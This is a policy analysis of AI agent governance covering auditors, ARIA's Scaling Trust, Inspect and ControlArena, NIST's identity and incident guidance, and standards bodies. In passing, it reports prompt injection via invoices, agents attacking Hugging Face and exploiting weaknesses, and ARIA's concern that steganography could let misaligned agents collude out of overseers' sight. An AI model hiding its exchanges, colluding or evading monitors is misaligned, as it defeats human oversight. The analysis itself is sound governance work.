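*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for biased auditing at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how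 much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI developer. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work affects what they report.

Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's result and financial interests between auditor and developer. These rules prevent the most blatant deals, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. SB 813 also bans result-based payment. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct by auditors, who can lose their registration. It also forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have better discouraged leniency toward a future employer.

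In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal centre would license these verifiers, receive their findings and have the power to revoke their licences. Verifiers would still depend on developers for business, but they would also risk losing their licences.

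Anthropic went further on payment in a policy framework published the same month, which suggested using government money or a common fund so that evaluators would not depend on any single developer. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and could publish their disagreements with its risk report. A common fund would not determine who picks the evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the developer should not make that choice either.

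Some developers have since promised to accept outside evaluators without waiting for a law. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company may notice problems that an annual visitor would miss, but may also grow close to colleagues and depend on the company for access. The right to publish criticism is therefore important.

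On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could bring auditors some work before 2028, but it is voluntary, so a company can hire a weak auditor, or none, without breaking the law. Like the pledges on embedded evaluators, it covers AI developers but not most of the companies that run agents.

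### Paper compliance and the cost to small firms

Critics of compulsory audits worry that companies will produce documents instead of safety. The Illinois law is open to this objection because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. The law does limit this risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security and internal use, and the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and explain its methods. Outsiders can also read and criticise the framework and the redacted report. This would expose an obviously weak framework, but not necessarily one that looks thorough and works badly.

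Paper compliance is more likely with agents because they change so often. A company may give an agent new tools a week after the audit. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, told Fathom that agents need continuous controls, including real-time monitoring of what they produce. An auditor could test those controls directly, for example by sending an agent a harmless imitation of a malicious invoice without warning and seeing whether anyone stops it. A company would find it harder to pass such a test with good paperwork alone.

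Cost is a serious objection to extending audits to everyone who runs an agent. A $100,000 audit is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $1 million. Large companies might welcome a rule that drives out small competitors. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers, but this leaves out most deployed agents.

Rules based on the danger of the task would be a better compromise than rules based only on company size. Nadkarni considers it unworkable for outside auditors to review every use of AI, but close to standard for them to review high-risk decisions. Under rules based on danger, a small firm whose agent handles medical records or large payments would need a check, while a florist whose agent answers emails would not.

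Small firms could also share the cost. If 10,000 shops use the same agent, its maker can pay $200,000 for one assessment and recover $20 from each shop. The assessment would not cover a shop that gives the agent unusual permissions, so the agent would need safe default settings and a warning when someone changes them. SB 813 moves toward sharing by directing the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already done for similar rules. Accuracy matters more when an assessment is shared, because a mistake would affect all 10,000 shops.

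## What do governments and philanthropies fund, and should governments do more now?

Even with new laws, insurance terms and government contracts, some governance tools will have no customer, so somebody has to fund them directly. Public agencies and donors already spend heavily on AI safety, but most of the money goes to research on models. The UK's main programme for agents focuses more on helping them deal with each other securely than on helping outsiders oversee them. The events of 2026 strengthened the case for governments to bring companies together and pay for small shared services, but the case for large public monitoring systems is still weak.

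### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £49.8 million on a programme called Scaling Trust. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), the aim is to build tools that let agents interact securely in untrusted settings while respecting their users' preferences. The money funds a testing ground called the Arena, open-source tools and fundamental research.

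The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on the Arena. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will win rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA had planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* funding page now lists the opening as early 2027.

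Each Arena challenge gives an agent a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data. The agent gets one score for completing the task and another for keeping to the policies. A shopping agent that finds a good laptop but reveals the buyer's maximum price would score well on the task and badly on the policies. ARIA has set aside an initial £8 million for prizes, including £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Competitors can keep their agents secret during the contest but must publish a winning agent to collect the money.

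The open-source tools cover four steps in an agreement between agents. Suppose a patient is willing to tell a researcher whether she has diabetes, but nothing else about her health. Her agent first turns that wish into a precise security policy. It then negotiates terms with the researcher's agent. Next, a "security reasoner" works out a method, probably a cryptographic one, to prove her diabetes status without handing over her medical record. Finally, her agent gives her evidence of what it disclosed. ARIA observes that such an arrangement now needs custom legal agreements and specialist software, which large drug companies can afford but small clinics can't.

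All software from the tools and research tracks must be open source, under both the MIT and the Apache 2.0 licences, so anyone may use, change or sell it. ARIA requires this because it expects that other companies would not adopt proprietary infrastructure. Teams keep ownership of what they developed before the grant, and ARIA may let them withhold some results in exceptional cases.

ARIA started with 14 short discovery projects between December 2025 and February 2026. Its *Scaling Trust* list includes one at Imperial College London on testing and securing interactions between agents, one at Cambridge on verifiable supply-chain data, and one at the company Inversed Tech on digital identity for robots. The list includes the project leaders' names but not the funding amounts. Judging by the titles, no project dealt with incident reporting, monitoring across companies or emergency stops.

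The first full call closed in March 2026, with awards due by June. ARIA has since funded teams from it and now accepts applications all year. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months.

### How much of it pays for oversight?

ARIA's call gives no separate budget for oversight, but the planned project sizes allow a rough estimate.

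| Part of the first round | Number planned | Size of each | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4–6 teams | £200,000–£2m | £0.8m–£12m |
| Research centres | 3 | £2m–£3m | £6m–£9m |
| Smaller research projects | 4–12 teams | £100,000–£300,000 | £0.4m–£3.6m |
| Arena prizes | – | – | £8m |

These parts add up to between £15 million and £33 million. The rest has to cover building the Arena, later rounds of grants and help with adoption.

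Of the four kinds of tool, reporting is closest to oversight. In its answers to *Scaling Trust* applicants, ARIA classes software for interpreting agents' activity as reporting and calls it important. But ARIA expects to focus mostly on negotiation and security reasoning. If reporting got a quarter of the largest possible tools budget, it would receive £3 million, or 6% of the programme, though it may well get less.

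Some of the other tools also restrain agents. For example, ARIA wants guardrails that stop an agent from negotiating away its user's security policy. People who send agents to bargain for them have good reason to buy such user-control tools, but people harmed outside the bargain gain much less from them.

Some of the technology could make oversight harder. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding document of ARIA's programme, lists abilities that give agents an advantage over people and ordinary software. One is steganographic communication, which hides the true nature of an exchange from anyone watching. ARIA admits that teaching agents cryptography may help misaligned agents or criminals collude against humans.

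Privacy tools create a similar conflict. ARIA wants lenders to be able to prove that they have deleted a customer's financial history after deciding on a loan. Deletion protects the customer from leaks, but an investigator who later suspects the lender's agent of discrimination may need the deleted data. A designer could keep a sealed copy for the courts, but the customer would then have to trust whoever holds it.

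The Arena is the part of the programme most like a public good. It will put agents from different developers together and pay people to find out how the agents fail, and companies that don't enter its contests can still learn from the results. ARIA plans to publish work by default after 60 days, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities, and to keep a registry of incidents. However, Hugging Face could not have used a registry of Arena incidents to find out whom to call when OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

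### ARIA's argument for using public money

ARIA concentrates on coordination and leaves it to the AI industry to make agents more capable and align them with their users' preferences. It gives three reasons why a public agency should pay for this work. The programme needs experts from many separate fields. Testing has to happen on neutral ground, which ARIA thinks no single AI company could provide. And researchers have focused on single agents and neglected groups of agents acting in the physical world.

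Neutrality is a good reason to fund the Arena publicly. If Google ranked Gemini against Claude and ChatGPT, its rivals would have grounds to distrust the result. Public money pays for rules that no developer controls and an obligation to publish. Private organisations can still do much of the work. Andon Labs, one of ARIA's partners in building the Arena, ran the office vending-machine test with Anthropic.

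ARIA's reasons are less convincing for the negotiation tools. Companies have already released several protocols for agents that shop, and a retailer or a customer might pay for an agent that bargains well. The advanced cryptography is further from a saleable product, so some of that work probably would not happen without a grant. But ARIA does not show which of its tools companies would have built anyway.

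It also hopes that by the end of the programme, market demand will keep the tools improving without public help. This is a sensible goal for a tool that needs only its first few users, such as an ID that becomes worthwhile once four firms recognise it. It is the wrong test for a tool whose benefits go mostly to outsiders, because the firms that use it gain too little to pay for it themselves when the subsidy ends.

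An example from ARIA suggests how transaction tools might eventually help outsiders. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents on a quiet street for the pollution the van causes. At 2 pence per household, driving past 50 homes would cost £1. Nobody would draw up contracts for such small sums today, but agents could do it almost for free. The van's owner still has no reason to pay unless residents have a legal right to keep the van out or charge the owner. Low-cost negotiation can make such a right practical, but somebody has to create the right and identify the vans.

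### Inspect, a tool the government maintains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote software called Inspect for its own tests and released it for free in May 2024.

A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, an agent that attempts them and a scorer that grades the results. For example, to find out whether an agent obeys malicious instructions in invoices, a tester could prepare 100 invoices, 20 of which contain a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The agent would process all 100 in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect real accounts. The scorer would count how many suppliers' bank details the agent had changed. Inspect records each step and can require approval before the agent uses a tool. Testers can run the same test on models from different developers, so a buyer can compare them.

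AISI also helped build ControlArena, a free library for testing whether monitors and restrictions can contain an agent that is trying to do harm. These tests are closely related to oversight, but Inspect and ControlArena are for experiments. A company that wants to watch its agents at work needs other software.

Inspect has attracted users who could have relied on their own tools. METR, a US non-profit that measures what agents can do, had already built and published a testing system called Vivaria but later moved its work to Inspect. This displacement was probably useful, since METR no longer had to maintain its own system and other researchers could reuse METR's tests more easily.

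### Other public and private money

The table lists some of the main programmes. The amounts cover different periods and often include work unrelated to agents, so adding them up would greatly overstate spending on agent governance.

| Funder and programme | Amount and date | What it pays for | Relation to agent governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Software with mathematical proofs of key properties | Indirect |
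| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m, announced in 2024 | Research on how society can withstand AI risks | Partial |
| AISI and partners, the Alignment Project | £15m at launch in 2025, later £27m | Research on aligning and controlling AI | Partial |
| US National Science Foundation, TRAILS | $20m | Research on trust in AI | Mostly general |
| European Commission, technical help for its AI Office | About €9m, tendered in 2025 | Evaluation of risks from general-purpose AI | One of six contracts concerns software for testing agents |
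| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $10m, announced in 2023 | Independent research on advanced models | Partial |
| OpenAI, research into agentic AI systems | $10,000–$100,000 per grant, announced in 2023 | Research on making agents safe | Direct |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety call | $40m planned in 2025 | Research on safer AI models | Partial |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15m endowment in 2021 | Research on cooperation among AI systems and people | Partial |

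Safeguarded AI, the largest item in the table, funds safety work of a different kind from agent governance. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to write security-critical software and use AI to help prove that the software has certain properties. This might make a bank's payment server much harder to break into, but it would not help the bank find the owner of an agent that tried to break in.

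American public funding is similarly general. TRAILS, a group of four universities led by the University of Maryland, awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects in August 2026. The grants range from $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026) and cover subjects such as safer drones, how people express trust in AI, and help for local governments. They are meant to start collaborations and produce early results that can attract more funding. A team could do useful research with $160,000 but could not run a shared monitoring service for long.

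The AI Safety Fund is the industry's nearest equivalent to a public grant programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several donors. Even if those four companies had paid all of the first $10 million, it would have cost them only $2.5 million each. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund in 2025, when the fund's outside administrator closed. This may be efficient, but an association of AI developers now runs a fund for independent research on its members' products.

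Coefficient Giving, a large American funder previously known as Open Philanthropy, supports some research specifically on agents. One of its grants funds work until June 2027 on agents that read screens and images, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. The researchers will study how attackers can hide instructions and how those instructions can spread between systems. The findings could help every company that runs such agents, but only if someone turns them into a filter and keeps it up to date as attackers adapt.

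Most of these programmes pay for research, which is only part of what governing agents requires. Unlike a research project, which can end with a paper, a public registry of agent IDs needs someone on call at all hours for as long as it exists.

### What happens to a tool after the grant

Suppose that, under ARIA's rules, a team of five gets £600,000 to spend a year building a guardrail that stops agents from giving away too much in negotiations.

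1. The team agrees milestones with ARIA and discusses progress every quarter. If the project stops looking worthwhile, the two sides can end it early.
2. Teams in the Arena try out the guardrail. A competitor who finds a hole in it gets a reward from ARIA, and the team fixes the hole while its grant lasts.
3. The team publishes the code under the two open licences, so any company can add it to its agents.
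4. In mid-2027, ARIA decides whether to give the most promising teams more money. It also plans to pay for engineers who work inside companies and adapt the tools to real problems.
5. After that, ARIA wants useful tools to become financially self-supporting. It will advise a team that starts a company, but won't pay to set the company up.

Maintaining the guardrail after the fifth step is the hard part. An open licence lets anyone repair the code but doesn't oblige or pay anyone to do it. If upkeep costs £150,000 a year and 500 companies use the guardrail, £300 a year from each would cover it, but each can wait for the others to pay, as OpenSSL's users did before Heartbleed. The original team could sell support or an improved version, though similar sales didn't fund enough maintenance at OpenSSL.

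Inspect has better prospects because AISI needs it for its own tests, so AISI's engineers notice when it breaks and have reason to fix it quickly. Meridian Labs, a research group, co-develops it, and outside contributors add tests and corrections. The code is on GitHub, and if AISI lost its budget, others could copy it and continue the work, but they would have to find new money to pay the people who know it best.

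Few grants are large enough to fund upkeep in advance. Setting aside a fifth of the £600,000 grant would pay for less than ten months of it. An endowment earning 4% a year would need £3.75 million to cover upkeep indefinitely, more than six times the grant.

Some governments now fund maintenance as a separate job. Germany created its Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay people to maintain open software that many others depend on, and its projects have included Log4j. A similar fund could take on agent tools once enough people use them. It would also have to drop some tools, because maintaining every old protocol would soon use up the money needed for more important ones.

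### The case for waiting and the case for starting early

Chan advises governments to start small. They could publish a cryptographic key for verifying official IDs, the one task that clearly needs governments. He expects this to be cheap where a country already has a digital ID system.

Otherwise, Chan wants governments to watch for problems. Consumer agencies could test whether people can control new agents, and whether the infrastructure treats agents from different companies fairly and works with rival systems. Cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses in how they use agents. Statistical agencies could count how many businesses use agents, while agencies responsible for power or water could find out where agents operate in critical systems. If private infrastructure were failing, governments could bring companies together to agree standards, regulate the companies,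 or set up trusted institutions to provide what is missing.

This advice leaves a lot of room for judgement, since Chan does not specify how bad the evidence has to be and lists that as a question for future research. He also thinks it could be worth convening companies even if private infrastructure is likely to be good enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about spending and building.

ARIA favors starting early. It assumes that agents will spread regardless of what the government does, and it wants them to have secure ways to interact before people depend on insecure ones. The slow adoption of safer internet routing lends some support to this view.

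A simple calculation helps to explain the dispute. Let C be the cost of building a tool now, q the chance that people will turn out to need it, d the chance that an early design will suit that need, and L the cost of having no suitable tool when the need arises, including the damage and the expense of adding one late. Building now is worthwhile when

q × d × L > C

Suppose the tool costs £10 million, there is an even chance that people will need it, and not having it would then cost £80 million. If the early design has a one-in-four chance of being right, the expected saving is £10 million, which equals the cost, so building now is no better or worse than waiting. The government should build if the chance is one in two, because the expected saving doubles to £20 million, but wait if it is one in ten, because the saving falls to £4 million.

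Waiting raises d, because designers learn from experience, but it also raises L, because companies settle into incompatible systems. For agent IDs, engineers already understand much of what is needed, and every new format makes agreement harder, so starting early looks sensible. For an emergency circuit breaker covering many companies, nobody knows which agents it should stop or how to spare the useful ones. A government that built one now would probably build the wrong thing, but it could still fund experiments, which cost little and improve the chance that a later design will work.

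### Have the conditions for further action been met?

Chan's July 2025 advice gave reasons for further action, including evidence that private infrastructure was insecure, treated agents unfairly, failed to work with rival systems or left systemic risks unaddressed. The evidence on each of these has since grown, but unevenly.

Security is the most ambiguous case. The malicious skills on ClawHub were a serious failure, but the OpenClaw project improved its security in response, as Chan had predicted private builders would. To justify intervening, a government would need to show that such repairs come too late or do too little. The attacker could still return with a new account, which is some evidence that they do too little.

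There are now signs that companies favor their own agents and services. Amazon blocked Meta's agent while promoting its own assistant, and OpenAI made its own checkout a factor in ranking merchants. Chan was particularly worried about infrastructure providers that also develop agents. Amazon's concerns about privacy and security may be sincere, and a retailer has some right to decide which agents can use its site. A competition authority could investigate whether Amazon holds its own assistant to the same rules, which would cost far less than building a public alternative.

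In 2025, Chan saw no evidence that rival systems were failing to work together. By April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found this problem among agent identity products. Chan's condition has therefore been met for agent identity, and his first remedy, bringing companies together to agree on a standard, now seems justified there. The same is not true of connecting agents to software, where MCP has spread widely without government help.

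The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of a gap in managing risks between companies. It justifies a public contact register, or at least a meeting where the large developers and cloud companies agree to run one. A register with five staff at £100,000 each would cost £500,000 a year, about 1% of Scaling Trust's budget. It could easily be worth the money even if it shortened only one serious attack every few years.

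The attack is much weaker evidence for pooled monitoring. Pooled monitoring is meant to catch attacks that no single business could recognise, like the one in Chan's inventory example, but here both companies noticed something wrong on their own systems. No incident described so far closely fits the pattern in Chan's example. This is slightly reassuring, though such an attack could go unnoticed without shared records. A trial with a few volunteers, perhaps banks that use the same invoice agent, would be a better next step than a national system.

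### Objections to public provision

Chan warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure. NIST's struggle with its vulnerability database partly supports this worry, although money and management were as much to blame as skill. Inspect is evidence against it, since a government team built the software and specialists chose it over their own. ARIA has also hired outside experts. The director of its *Scaling Trust* programme co-founded Flashbots, which develops technology for the Ethereum blockchain, and an external adviser led cryptography research at Protocol Labs, according to the programme's staff page. They are well qualified, and their backgrounds may help explain why the programme puts so much of its effort into cryptography.

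Surveillance is a better reason for governments not to run some tools themselves. Many people would refuse to let the state watch what their agents buy, read and write, and Chan expects that such fears could stop users from adopting public infrastructure. The risk depends largely on what the tool records. A contact register holds the addresses of companies' servers and some telephone numbers, whereas pooled monitoring could reveal customers' medical appointments or political donations. People can sometimes be identified even from anonymised records. A government can pay for such a system without running it, by funding an independent body that answers narrow questions and deletes the data quickly, though a later government might still demand access.

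Chan also fears that lobbying could make public infrastructure less effective or harder to use. For example, a large AI company might press for an ID system that only large companies can afford to join. Grants can be influenced too, and critics already question where ARIA's money goes. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. One recipient, the investment firm Pillar VC, had set up its British subsidiary a day before receiving £10.9 million to run fellowships. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts ensure benefits return there.

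Those awards raise the question of who gains from Scaling Trust, although they don't prove that anybody lobbied for them, and fellowships have little to do with governing agents. Scaling Trust also accepts foreign applicants if their work benefits the UK. Its open licences prevent a recipient from keeping the tools to itself, but they let an American company use British-funded code for free. ARIA admits that it is still working out how the UK can capture some of the value. British taxpayers can fairly complain about this when the code is for a negotiation tool, but it matters less for a tool that stops agents from causing damage, because British websites are safer when foreign agents use it too.

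Public money can also displace private effort. If a company would have spent £600,000 on a tool and a £1 million grant replaces that spending, the public has paid £1 million for £400,000 of extra work. Free public software such as Inspect may also take customers from companies such as Braintrust, which sells its own tests for agents. There is little sign so far that this has deterred investors. Agent security startups were still raising money in the autumn of 2026, more than two years after Inspect came out, though most of them sell protection for agents already in use and so hardly compete with it.

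Grants are most likely to displace private spending where a private buyer already exists. A grant for a better bargaining agent may pay for something that a shop or its customers would have bought. A grant for a contact register or a trial of pooled monitoring has less private spending to displace. A funder could check this by first asking the companies that would benefit to pay for the work themselves. If enough of them agreed, the funder could spend the grant elsewhere.

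## What can standards bodies provide, and who does their work?

Grants can pay for a tool, but a tool such as an agent ID also needs many companies to agree on one format. Companies usually agree on such technical specifications in standards bodies. These bodies can settle a common format fairly cheaply, but they rarely run the services that depend on it and cannot make anyone use it. Most of the people who write the specifications work for companies that sell agents or security products, and they tend to address their employers' problems first.

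### What an agent ID needs besides a specification

A specification is a document that tells engineers how to make compatible products. For an agent ID, it would set out what the ID contains, who signs it and how a recipient checks the signature. An implementation is software that follows the specification. An operated service is a running system with staff, such as a registry that issues IDs and cancels those of hijacked agents. A duty is a rule that requires companies to use the ID, and can come from a law, a contract or a large platform.

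The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the code for organisations that trade in financial markets, has all four. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplied only the specification.

| What a working ID needs | LEI | Agent IDs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An ISO standard defines the 20-character code | Several competing drafts |
| Implementation | Issuers, banks and data firms have their own software | Vendors sell products with incompatible formats |
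| Operated service | Approved issuers, which GLEIF oversees | A few small registries that most companies don't recognise |
| Duty | An EU rule has applied to investment firms' clients since 2018 | No general duty, though some shops and platforms set their own terms |

Standards bodies usually write a specification and stop there, for practical reasons. Part-time experts can finish a document and go back to their jobs, but a registry needs permanent staff, steady income and someone to take responsibility if it cancels the wrong ID. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority is an exception. It keeps the lists of codes that internet protocols use, but those lists change slowly, and computers don't have to consult them for every transaction.

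Finland has a service close to what agents need. Its Suomi.fi e-Authorizations system lets a website check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The article reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist, rated existing government systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She rated confirmation that a particular action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

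### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, can bring private companies together, write guidance on agents and build working examples, but it can't compel companies to follow its advice. On 17 February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three kinds of work: helping industry write standards and lead in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The stated aims are to give people enough confidence to adopt agents and to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Those aims favour tools that reassure customers, though the security research could also help outsiders.

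The identity project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from products already on sale. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said the paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). He said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. The identity community disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or start again, though more people favoured adapting them.

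Some of the problems are old. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, NIST warns that people are sharing their passwords with agents. A shop may then be unable to tell an agent from its owner, which makes it harder to settle a dispute over who placed an order. Businesses can fix this for their own agents by giving each one a separate identity. They have much less control over customers' agents, so NIST thinks the secure method will also have to be the easy one. It also warns against asking people to approve everything, because they soon click "allow" without reading.

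NIST published ten principles on 27 October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Harold Booth wrote with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. For the purchase of a $45 charger, this would mean roughly the following:

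- The agent has credentials of its own and never borrows the buyer's password.
- Its permission covers this purchase only, expires soon afterwards, and can be withdrawn by the buyer at any time.
- What the agent may do is fixed separately from what it decides to try, so a malicious web page cannot talk it into a higher limit.
- A person has to step in when the stakes rise.
- The agent cannot alter the record of what it did.

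NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide that gives companies working example systems and explains in detail how to build them. The guide would be voluntary, and someone other than NIST would still have to run a registry.

### NIST's guidance on rogue agents

NIST separately published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

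Many of the practices are about containment. Developers should give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to stop them quickly. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit security weaknesses. After an incident, they should confirm that containment works before restarting the agents. The last three practices are coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

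The guidance would have been relevant when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It tells each developer to create a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has harmed them. This would help a victim who already suspects OpenAI, but one who can't tell whose agent is attacking would still have to guess which developer to contact. A shared register could solve that problem, but somebody would have to run it.

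The definition of an incident also leaves out actions by hijacked agents. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. If a thief hides an instruction in an invoice and a bank's agent obeys it, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. It's reasonable to separate agents that break their limits from hijacked ones, and ordinary cybersecurity rules may cover the hijacking. But a company that built its reporting system around this definition alone could miss the attack that Chan imagines, in which one malicious instruction hijacks many firms' agents.

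Ariel Parnes, who co-founded a security company, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The guidance mentions affected parties, but its advice is for the organisation running the agent. It does not give a victim a way to identify that organisation or require it to answer.

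The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. A common definition would help companies compare reports, although the agencies leave severity scores to future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May, which drew more than 400 people, wanted common formats for recording and reporting incidents. They also noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, so a company may have to cancel the agent's credentials too. Even with common formats, somebody has to read the reports, as NASA's staff do in aviation.

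### The Agentic AI Foundation

NIST wants industry to lead on standards, and much of that work now takes place in the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation opened on 9 December 2025 with three projects, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, free software for running agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to agents that write code. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that its membership had grown from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October.

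The price of membership depends on the tier:

| Tier | Fee | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000–$370,000 | A guaranteed board seat and a seat on the Technical Committee |
| Gold | $200,000–$220,000 | Shared representation on the board |
| Silver | $5,000–$95,000, depending on number of employees | May join working groups |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits and universities | May take part in the community, but has no vote or board seat |

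The Agentic AI Foundation lists lower fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Its eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Each Platinum member appoints one person to it, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the foundation's board, says that anyone may watch the committee's meetings, which are recorded. Outsiders can therefore see more easily how the eight companies reach a decision, but they can't vote.

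The foundation also has seven working groups, which any member may join. They cover identity and trust, security and privacy, records of what agents do, risk and regulation, reliability, business workflows, and buying and selling by agents.

The identity and trust group works on how agents can manage identities, establish trust for transactions, and act independently while a person stays involved. The groups send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. Nalley first says that Platinum members chair the groups, then that the chairs come from both the Platinum and Gold tiers, so it is unclear how much the top tier controls the groups.

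At least four of the seven subjects concern governance, which is more than one would expect if paying members cared only about sales. But so far the foundation's most visible results are protocols and software. On 26 January, less than seven weeks after opening, it released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a connected service show forms, charts and other interactive displays inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the extension together from earlier work by OpenAI and a community project. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code adopted it within a month.

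By October the foundation had ten projects. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that the newest four cover a common interface to different companies' models, reusable guidance for agents, training environments and running tasks in isolation. OpenAI contributed the interface, which draws on an OpenAI product. The isolation project has a clear use in governance because isolation can contain an agent that misbehaves. None of the four would let a stranger trace an agent or report an incident.

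A list of projects understates the governance work, because a working group can also improve an existing protocol, and MCP has already needed such improvements. OAuth, the usual system for granting limited access, traditionally relies on developers registering their software with a service in advance. But MCP connects programs that have never dealt with each other, and an attacker can exploit this to trick a user into granting access. MCP's maintainers have proposed a way for programs to identify themselves without advance registration, and tests of whether products follow the rules. Security that MCP's own users need is therefore advancing along with the protocol, while work that would mainly help outsiders has produced fewer results.

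### Agent work at other standards bodies

Several older organisations are working on parts of the same problem, and membership fees are less of a barrier at some of them.

| Body | Work that affects agents | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Signed requests from bots, credentials for running programs, and delegation | Anyone, as an individual, with no membership fee |
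| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Community groups on agent protocols and on how websites can offer functions to agents | Community groups are free, while its formal working groups consist mainly of fee-paying members |
| OpenID Foundation | Login and permission standards, with a community group on AI identity | Companies and individual experts |
| ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | A standard for how organisations manage their use of AI | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint |
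| CEN and CENELEC, the main European bodies | Standards to support the EU's AI Act | Mostly experts from national standards bodies |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | A focus group on trust and identity for people and agents | Anyone with a free account |

The IETF's work is the most directly useful for long chains of agents. One draft, Transaction Tokens, would carry a record of the original permission from one program to the next. If a buyer's agent passes the charger purchase to a second agent, the token could ensure that the second has no more authority than the first. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN gives programs a common way to check with a separate system whether to allow an action. NIST mentions both as promising. It also reports that the FIDO Alliance, a standards group for login methods, is in the early stages of studying credentials that link agents to their users.

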